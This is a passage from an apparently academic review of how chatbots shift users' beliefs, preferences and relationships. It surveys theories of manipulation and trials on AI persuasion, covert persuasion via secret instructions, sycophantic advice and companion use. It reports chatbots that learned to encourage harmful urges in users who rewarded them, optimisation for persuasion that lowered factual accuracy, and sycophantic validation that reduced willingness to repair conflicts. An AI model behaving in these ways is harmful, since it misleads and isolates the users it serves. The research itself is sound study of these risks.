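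*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests a tool for warning users about manipulation, treats a shift in belief as a measurable early effect. Measuring this shift helps detect influence, but its size alone does not establish harm, because a belief can shift as far towards the truth as away from it.

### When the person is glad of the change

Now suppose that in month 4 the user calls the break with the sibling the best decision of the year. Both formal definitions take a utility function as given, but the user has had two, and the reply did harm under the old one and good under the new one.

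The reason to judge the reply by the user's earlier preferences is that the reply helped to produce the later ones. If later approval were enough to rule out harm, sufficiently thorough indoctrination would never harm anybody. But if we judged by earlier preferences, we would also have to count many of the ordinary changes of growing up as harms, and the user's old loyalty may have been a habit of putting up with bad treatment.

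The later self's judgment also matters, because that self has to live with the result and overruling a contented adult is condescending. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they would want, such as how much time to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They accept that philosophers dispute whether the judgments of a person's earlier and later selves can be compared, and that platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers.

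Contentment can also be a response to having lost something. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this from learning, whose effects should last even if the lost option returns. As a rough test, if the sibling phones in month 6 to make peace and the user's contempt disappears within minutes, the contempt was probably a way of coping with the loss.

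The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues against relying on preferences alone, because people adapt to their circumstances. *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a poor region of India who were malnourished and had no clean water, but did not see their condition as unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare it with. Nussbaum therefore judges lives partly by a list of things people should be able to do and be, including having attachments to others. By this standard, an influence that destroys someone's capacity for close relationships harms them even if they are content. Someone who leaves one cruel relative and keeps a dozen friends has not lost anything on the list, since they can still have attachments to others. The objection is that people's lives are judged by a list someone else wrote.

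One compromise is to ask what the user would want if fully informed. This works well when the new preference rests on a mistake. For example, one could show the user the sibling's messages and see whether the approval lasts. It works less well for changes that no information can convey in advance. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that an experience such as having a child can teach a person what it is like and change what they care about at the same time, so they cannot properly assess the later life beforehand.

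Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving weight to the values of past, present and future selves. To adapt the idea to this case, suppose the earlier self rates contact with the sibling at 1 and a break at 0, while the later self rates contact at 0.4 and a break at 0.8. With weight w on the earlier self, contact scores 0.4 + 0.6w and the break scores 0.8 − 0.8w, so the break scores lower when w is above about 0.29. As in formal models of changing preferences, the result depends entirely on the weights. In the sibling case, the later self would not have existed without the reply, so it is not obvious why its values should get any weight.

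A user's later approval of a change is best treated as evidence that the change did not harm them. This evidence is weak when the same influence produced both the change and the approval, and stronger if the user still approves after learning the facts that the influence left out. The sibling's loss is the same whether or not the user approves.

### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and coercion

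An influence can be wrong without making its target worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) notes that people still argue over whether nudges that benefit their targets are wrongfully manipulative.

A companion app's owner might earn more if a user skips a visit to a sibling. The app persuades the user if it points out that the trains are on strike, and deceives the user if it invents the strike. It coerces the user if it threatens to delete their saved conversations, so that staying home is the only acceptable choice. It manipulates the user if, just as they are about to leave, it brings up an old insult from the sibling, even if the insult was real.

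Philosophers disagree about what makes the last case manipulation. In an influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits the timing of the insult but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice and still call manipulative. On trickery accounts, manipulation involves a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to the facts. On pressure accounts, it involves a penalty that the influencer imposes for saying no. Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence, which can be overt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, the influencer is careless about whether the method reveals good reasons to the target.

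Carroll and colleagues analyse AI manipulation along four axes and find a problem with each:

- **Incentive.** A system may never act on an incentive to influence people, and an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance.
- **Intent.** Nobody agrees on how to measure it in a machine, but ignoring it would count harmful accidents during a system's trial and error.
- **Covertness.** They think manipulation probably requires it. But users don't understand most of how these systems work, and it is unclear which kinds of ignorance count.
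- **Harm.** Deciding which changes of mind are harmful requires value judgments that will be politically contentious.

Some researchers avoid the last problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that software that orders maths exercises to improve students' understanding would then count as manipulative, even though that improvement is the reason for using it.

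### Can a system without intent manipulate?

If manipulation requires intent in the ordinary sense, a recommender cannot manipulate anyone, and often nobody at the company intends the result either. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by philosophers who argue that manipulation does not require intent, describes a hypothetical engineer who builds a video feed to match people's interests. Without the engineer expecting it, the feed learns to show extremist propaganda and gun advertisements, because sympathisers and frightened opponents both keep watching.

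Dropping intent without replacing it makes the concept of manipulation too broad. The same post describes Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling an ex-partner and is overcome by a desire to drink. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reason but has not manipulated him. The philosophers therefore add a condition that the behaviour must occur partly because it tends to have that influence. The stranger's effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way, whereas the feed shows propaganda because propaganda keeps people watching.

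Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, thinks this is progress but doubts that anyone can explain individual outputs of a deep neural network. Graff instead proposes asking whether an influence predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whether the influencer could have refrained, similar to the legal test for negligence.

The doubt is weaker when researchers control the training. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, trained on a mix of users, encouraged harmful urges only in those who rewarded it. This is good evidence that the chatbot learned the behaviour because it raised ratings, although nobody confirmed this by inspecting the network. Outsiders can seldom run such a comparison on a commercial product, so Graff's test is more practical there. Graff's test also places responsibility on the company, as does the Cardiff post.

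A guilt trip that a model has copied from a novel is a less clear case. The model did not learn it by being rewarded for influencing the user, but guilt trips are common in human writing partly because they work on people.

### Three test cases

**Accurate news that causes despair.** A reader follows truthful reports of a war and becomes despondent. Compared with not reading, the reader has lost peace of mind and gained an understanding of events. Richens and colleagues measure harm and benefit separately, which describes this case better than a single verdict would. If the reader wanted to know, that counts heavily in favour of the news. An editor who ran the reports because the war matters has not manipulated anyone, but a feed that selects them because despondent people scroll for longer meets the explanatory condition in the Cardiff post. The feed's selection can also mislead even when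 every report is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions real, recent plane crashes to keep another person off a flight.

When flattery makes a user happier but more isolated, it is a benefit if U measures only mood, but may well be a harm if U includes friendships. Asking the user doesn't help much, because the flattery has probably raised their opinion of the flatterer. Elster's test is better. If an old friend's invitation revives the user's wish for company, their contentment was partly an adaptation to isolation. The harm is doubtful if the user always preferred solitude. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the flattery qualifies only if the reason for the praise is hidden, since the praise itself is in plain sight. It fits a definition based on trickery more easily, because it leaves the user with an inflated opinion of themselves.

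**A true argument that leads to a bad decision.** A chatbot explains, correctly, that shares have usually outgrown savings accounts over long periods. The user invests next month's rent, the market falls, and the landlord begins eviction. The reply did harm compared with the user leaving the money alone. Whether that harm was foreseeable depends on what the user had told the chatbot. Suppose a typical saver has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 30. The expected benefit is 9 and the expected harm is 3, so the advice is good as long as harm counts less than three times as much as benefit. Someone who needs the money in a month might have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 30, for an expected benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 15. If the user never mentioned the rent, this was honest persuasion that turned out badly. If the user did mention it and the reply didn't address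 it, the argument would still be true, but it would have drawn attention away from the most important fact. Under an account that defines manipulation as trickery, that could count as manipulation.

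## What experiments show about changed beliefs and later actions

The chatbot's answer could separate the siblings only if it lowered the user's opinion of the sibling, the lower opinion lasted until day 3, and the user acted on it. Most experiments on these steps are about politics. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot that argues for a position and others to chat about a harmless topic, then compare the two groups. These trials leave little doubt that a conversation can change a belief. There is less evidence on how long the change lasts and what people do as a result, and very little on whether beliefs change when nobody has asked people to discuss the subject.

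### Changing a belief

In the largest of these trials, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it. After about nine minutes, people had moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the statement than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

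Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, while giving them information about the user added less than half a point. Many of the extra claims were wrong. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

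The team also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The score did not measure accuracy, and the drop in accuracy is what we would expect from the covariance condition.

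Ratings from the people in the conversation might not have revealed the false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

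That study mainly compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 6,923 participants and a control group that chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

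Opinions about famous politicians change less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in the accompanying commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100 among more than 2,300 participants. They note that this is still more than political advertising usually achieves. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the trial is a poor guide to influence that people don't expect.

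### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 British trials, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

Lin and colleagues questioned their American participants again more than a month later and concluded that about a third of the effect remained. They related each person's change at follow-up to that person's change right after the chat. The slope was 0.34, so someone who had moved 10 points was still, on average, about 3.4 points from where they started. The team's simulations showed that this method detects a lasting effect more reliably than comparing the two groups directly. But in the simulations, the chatbot caused every immediate change. Real people also revise their answers for reasons unrelated to the candidate the chatbot favoured, and the slope includes those revisions. Comparing the groups directly gave a similar figure, 26%,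 but the team could not distinguish the remaining effect from zero.

The longest follow-up is in the study of expert persuaders. In September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered their main experiments in advance but not this follow-up.

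One other trial measured the decline repeatedly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a pilot in which 4,423 people used a chatbot. If social media came up, the chatbot either stressed the benefits of social media for mental health or gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to raise the subject. The table shows the share of the first measured effect that remained at several later surveys, alongside the other results.

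| What people discussed | Time since the first measurement | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 58% |
| British policies, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Harris or Trump | Over a month | 34% by the slope, 26% by direct comparison |
| Social media and mental health | 8 weeks | 35% |
| Social media and mental health | 9 weeks | 16% (indistinguishable from zero) |
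| British policies, with several newer models | Median of 10 months | 14% |

Together, these figures suggest that the change fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month and 39% was left after the first, less than 0.01% would be left after ten. A curve that fits better has a part that fades and a part that stays:

S(t) = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.29^t

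where S is the share remaining after t months. It gives 39% at one month and 14% at ten because those two results set its numbers. It also gives 51% at three weeks and 21% at nine, not far from the social media pilot.

The curve is only an illustration, since it joins results from different models, topics and groups of people. The comparison group got a neutral chat in one trial, a balanced account in another and an argument for the rival candidate in a third. The ten-month result includes some people who answered after only five months. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. None of these trials shows what happens when people go back to the same chatbot and hear the same view again.

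Smaller experiments have found lasting changes in moral outlook, but they followed people for only about two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked with a chatbot that favoured duties and rules moved towards that view, but part of the shift had faded by the two-week follow-up. A shift towards judging actions by their consequences held steady. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports altered moral judgments after 14–16 days, but only 47 people completed the follow-up.

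In the sibling case, the user's new opinion needs to last only three days. On the illustrative curve, about 90% of the change would remain by then. Opinions about relatives may change differently from opinions about policies, partly because people keep meeting their relatives and learning more about them. But if the siblings have the confrontation and stop speaking, the break can continue after the opinion that led to it has faded. A small effect on belief after ten months therefore does not rule out a large effect on someone's life.

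### Correcting false beliefs

The same process can do good. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they had given for it, while a control group talked with it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% among those who discussed it, and the effect had not faded two months later. This effect was more durable than the political changes above, perhaps because a specific rebuttal gives people a reason they can remember, though no trial has compared the two directly.

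Others have repeated the result. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that such dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which the average reduction in conspiracy belief was 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.45 would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 67th percentile.)

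Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for a conspiracy theory, and belief rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew exactly which claims were false and had them corrected straight away. A company can't do this if it doesn't know that its chatbot has misled someone.

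Correcting beliefs one at a time may not make people better at judging for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people through four weeks of sessions in which a chatbot helped them tell true information from false. They did well with its help, but their unaided accuracy on new items declined from week to week. This is a trend over time, so it is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups. But some skills do seem to improve. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a trial with 400 people and a control group, reflective conversations with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The gain was just as large 14 days later.

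### Getting people to act

Most persuasion trials measure only what people say they think. Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, and about one in 25 Americans changed their answer. In similar trials in Canada and Poland, about one in ten did. But David Rand, one of the senior authors, says in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

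Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured actions directly in two trials with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked with an AI that urged them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group had a neutral conversation with an AI. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations, roughly seven minutes long, raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more likely to give money to the organisation.

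In the second trial, average support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first trial, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, fairly strong correlations in either direction would also fit the data. Better evidence comes from one strategy, giving people information about the issue. It was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signatures by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A mixture of all the strategies raised them the most, by 23.7 points.

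The AI probably changed some people's minds and prompted others to act on views they already held. It changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. Suppose 100 supporters all rate a petition 7 out of 7, and a conversation with the AI raises the number who sign from 30 to 55. Their average rating is still 7, so a survey of beliefs would show no effect. It would also miss any effect of helping people plan when to act or getting them to make small commitments first, two of the strategies that worked well.

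This matters for chatbots that agree with their users. The user in the sibling case may already have been fairly sure that the sibling was in the wrong. The chatbot's approval might change that opinion very little but still lead the user to make a phone call they had only half planned. A developer who checked only for changes in belief would conclude that the answer had no effect. The petition trials do not show that this happens in family quarrels, where people have far more at stake than when they sign a petition. Participants could also sign straight after the chat, so the trials do not cover the delay that makes many harms hard to see.

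The study of expert persuaders did measure a delayed action. In its last experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made a new choice. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on this second choice, but the first donations were not reversed.

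### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all of these trials, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversations. Outside a study, most people seldom ask a chatbot about any given political issue, and a chatbot that keeps raising one may annoy them. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and people quickly noticed. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a subtler effort could achieve.

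They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
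- 1,106 people had the unmodified chatbot throughout.
- 632 people had the unmodified chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question about paying every adult $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, the covert arguments would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect.

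The researchers considered several explanations. The models could persuade people. In a separate test, single conversations about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. A more obvious problem was that the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the app halfway through.

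But low exposure explains only part of the result. When the researchers adjusted for people who never received an argument for the assigned side, the estimated effect rose to only 0.068. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. A brief aside in a conversation about something else probably changes opinions much less than a sustained argument does.

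Timing also makes the gap look larger. The team measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, though these people were not a random group. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. If it had faded like the effects in the British trials, about 0.14 would have remained after a month.

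Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it less during the study. The team also generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that the chatbot had answered with a covert argument. A reward model trained on people's preferences generally scored the covert replies higher. Training on user ratings may therefore discourage a chatbot from lecturing people on subjects they did not raise, but do less to discourage passing remarks.

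Velez and colleagues note that their design could overstate or understate how persuasive a model would be in practice. They chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move and paid people to keep chatting, which probably made persuasion easier. But they used only a written instruction to make the model persuasive, whereas a company could train it to be. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

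The experiment is good evidence that slipping occasional political remarks into unrelated chats does not change opinions much. It is less informative about personal advice, where the user brings up the subject and wants to discuss it at length. When someone describes a quarrel with a sibling, the chatbot can respond to it immediately, while the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening. The open conversation is closer to personal advice in length and focus, but there the chatbot argued against what people already thought, whereas a sycophantic chatbot tells them that they are right.

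## What experiments show about mood, relationships and dependence

In some trials, people describe a quarrel to a chatbot that takes their side, much like the user in the sibling case. Others follow people who talk to a chatbot regularly for days or weeks. Most of the trials measure both how much people liked the chatbot and how they fared in some other respect. When researchers vary how much a chatbot agrees with people, these two measures tend to move in opposite directions, though the effects are modest. The trials of advice and companionship have more mixed results, and none of them provides much evidence about the delusions and suicidal crises that worry people most.

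### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on sycophantic advice, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third. In the two vignette experiments, 1,605 people each imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had blamed the writer, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either defended or criticised the writer's behaviour.

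In the live experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed a sycophantic version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and a critical version to treat them as the opposite. The table shows how the people who talked to the sycophantic version differed from those who talked to the critical one.

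| Measured straight afterwards | First vignette experiment | Second vignette experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |

These percentages come from a scale of 1 to 7. People's willingness to repair (to apologise, make things better and change their own behaviour) was about 5 after a critical reply. A sycophantic reply lowered it by 1.45 points in the first experiment and by 0.49 in the live chats. People also said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot with similar questions.

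The same change to the reply therefore raised the rating and made people less willing to make peace. If that reluctance is a harm, training on ratings would make it more common. The forum's verdict gives some reason to call it a harm in the vignettes, but in the live chats nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

The comparison also doesn't establish that flattery made people more stubborn. The alternative was a chatbot that disapproved, so the difference may come entirely from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often read neutral replies as agreement. They measured intentions within minutes and did not check whether anyone later apologised. Their closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute.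 About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

Obvious safeguards did not help. Sycophantic replies had about the same effect whether they sounded warm or machine-like, and whether people thought a human or an AI had written them. People trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but were just as influenced. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

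Commercial chatbots often behaved like the sycophantic version. Across the 11 models the team tested in 2025, replies endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. For posts where forum readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove the validating language from each reply. In their main trial, which lasted three weeks, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The suggested topics involved questionable choices, such as ending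 a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval could do harm.

Compared with the neutral group, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt better and more understood after their conversations, found them more helpful, and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The next table shows this result alongside the other outcomes, measured in standard deviations.

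| Outcome over three weeks | Sycophantic minus neutral | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
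| Rating oneself above people one knows | +0.11 | No, but close |

A difference of 0.20 would put the average user of the sycophantic chatbot at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. This effect is small, and the team had preregistered the measure as exploratory. Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice changed. The sycophantic chatbot also affected people's general mood over the three weeks no differently from the other chatbots.

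The researchers suspect that other people seem less understanding when compared with a chatbot that readily offers understanding. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. But the team could not randomly assign how understood people felt, only which chatbot they used, so something else could explain the link between the gap and satisfaction. A bad month with family, for example, could by itself narrow the gap and lower satisfaction.

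Another possible explanation is that people came away thinking worse of whoever they had complained about. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this separately with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other person's side.

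That result is some evidence against the sibling case, in which the damage begins when the user's opinion of the sibling falls. It also strengthens the suspicion that the critical chatbot accounts for much of Cheng and colleagues' results. But both findings could be right, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise to them, and the petition trials found that a chatbot can change what people do while hardly changing their opinions.

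A sycophantic chatbot may also make people less likely to get a second opinion. In another experiment, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult about a problem, then discussed the problem with a chatbot. After using the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (0.26). If the user in the sibling case had a sensible friend, these effects might keep the user from consulting that friend. But time spent with others did not fall in the three-week trial, so any lost conversations were too few to detect.

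Letting people choose does not solve the problem. When 500 people had short conversations with all three unlabeled versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Almost half preferred another version, so a company that trains on average ratings would also override their preferences.

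### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

A chatbot's rating on the first day can be a poor guide to its rating in the fourth week. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that goes with friendly, self-disclosing talk. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

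In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because the warm versions had lost some appeal and the cold ones had gained some. People never found the warm versions more helpful. Early ratings therefore exaggerate how much people will keep enjoying a friendly chatbot.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. People with warm versions felt about six points sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month while their sense of being understood declined. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their emotional or social health. Much of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly be a reaction to the ending rather than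 a steadily increasing need.

Given these results, the effect of measuring for longer would depend on what a company measured. Asking for ratings after a month instead of on day one would weaken the case for a very friendly chatbot, but counting return visits over the same month might strengthen it, because people can come back to something they enjoy less than they used to. Both the ratings and the attachment peaked at moderate warmth. On the team's scale from −1 to +1, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already on the warm side.

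### Advice that people follow

Advice can do harm outside the conversation only if somebody acts on it. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a problem with their health, career or relationships and the rest about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received some advice.

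People seemed to give little weight to the stakes. More than 60% reported following advice even when a language model had classified it as high-stakes (consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming). Overall sycophancy was not clearly related to whether people followed the advice. A later exploratory analysis did link flattery to following advice more often, but the researchers had not varied flattery experimentally, and people who invite it may differ in other ways.

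The advice did not measurably improve people's well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies, and at the follow-up the two groups were about the same. Within each group, people who followed the advice said it had made them feel better, and their well-being had improved more than that of people who didn't follow it. This was equally true of advice about hobbies, so the most likely explanation is that people who follow advice, or say they do, were already more ready to change.

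A company that asked users whether its advice had helped would therefore get positive answers that a comparison between randomly assigned groups does not support. Well-being did not fall either, which is reassuring, but the researchers used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

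Repeated advice from a chatbot may make people less comfortable asking other people for advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third had their answers to a long questionnaire. In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by and found it more useful and competent, and personalisation made no difference to these changes.

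By the end, people with the first two versions said they had become less comfortable taking a problem to acquaintances, friends or experts. Those whose chatbot was given the questionnaire did not show this decline. The difference between them and people whose chatbot had no information about its user was clear for experts and borderline for friends. The researchers speculate that a chatbot with information about its user feels more like a machine and so makes a poorer substitute for a person. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much comfort would have changed over five days without one.

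### Companions and heavy use

Two other trials looked at loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their dealings with friends and family, and those who most wanted company were more likely to see it that way. The measure of this effect did not distinguish good effects from bad ones.

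With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations. This trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction. Its results do make it unlikely that three weeks of light use greatly changes the average person's social life, for better or worse.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run by a team that included researchers from OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. Someone whose relationship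 ended in the second week, for example, might well use the chatbot more and feel lonelier in the fourth. The team adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that would not account for events during the trial.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Among people with equal daily use, those using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic did, but also less dependent. Even these comparisons are flawed, because voice led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day with the expressive voice against four with text. Comparing people at six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with average users of the expressive voice,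 which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

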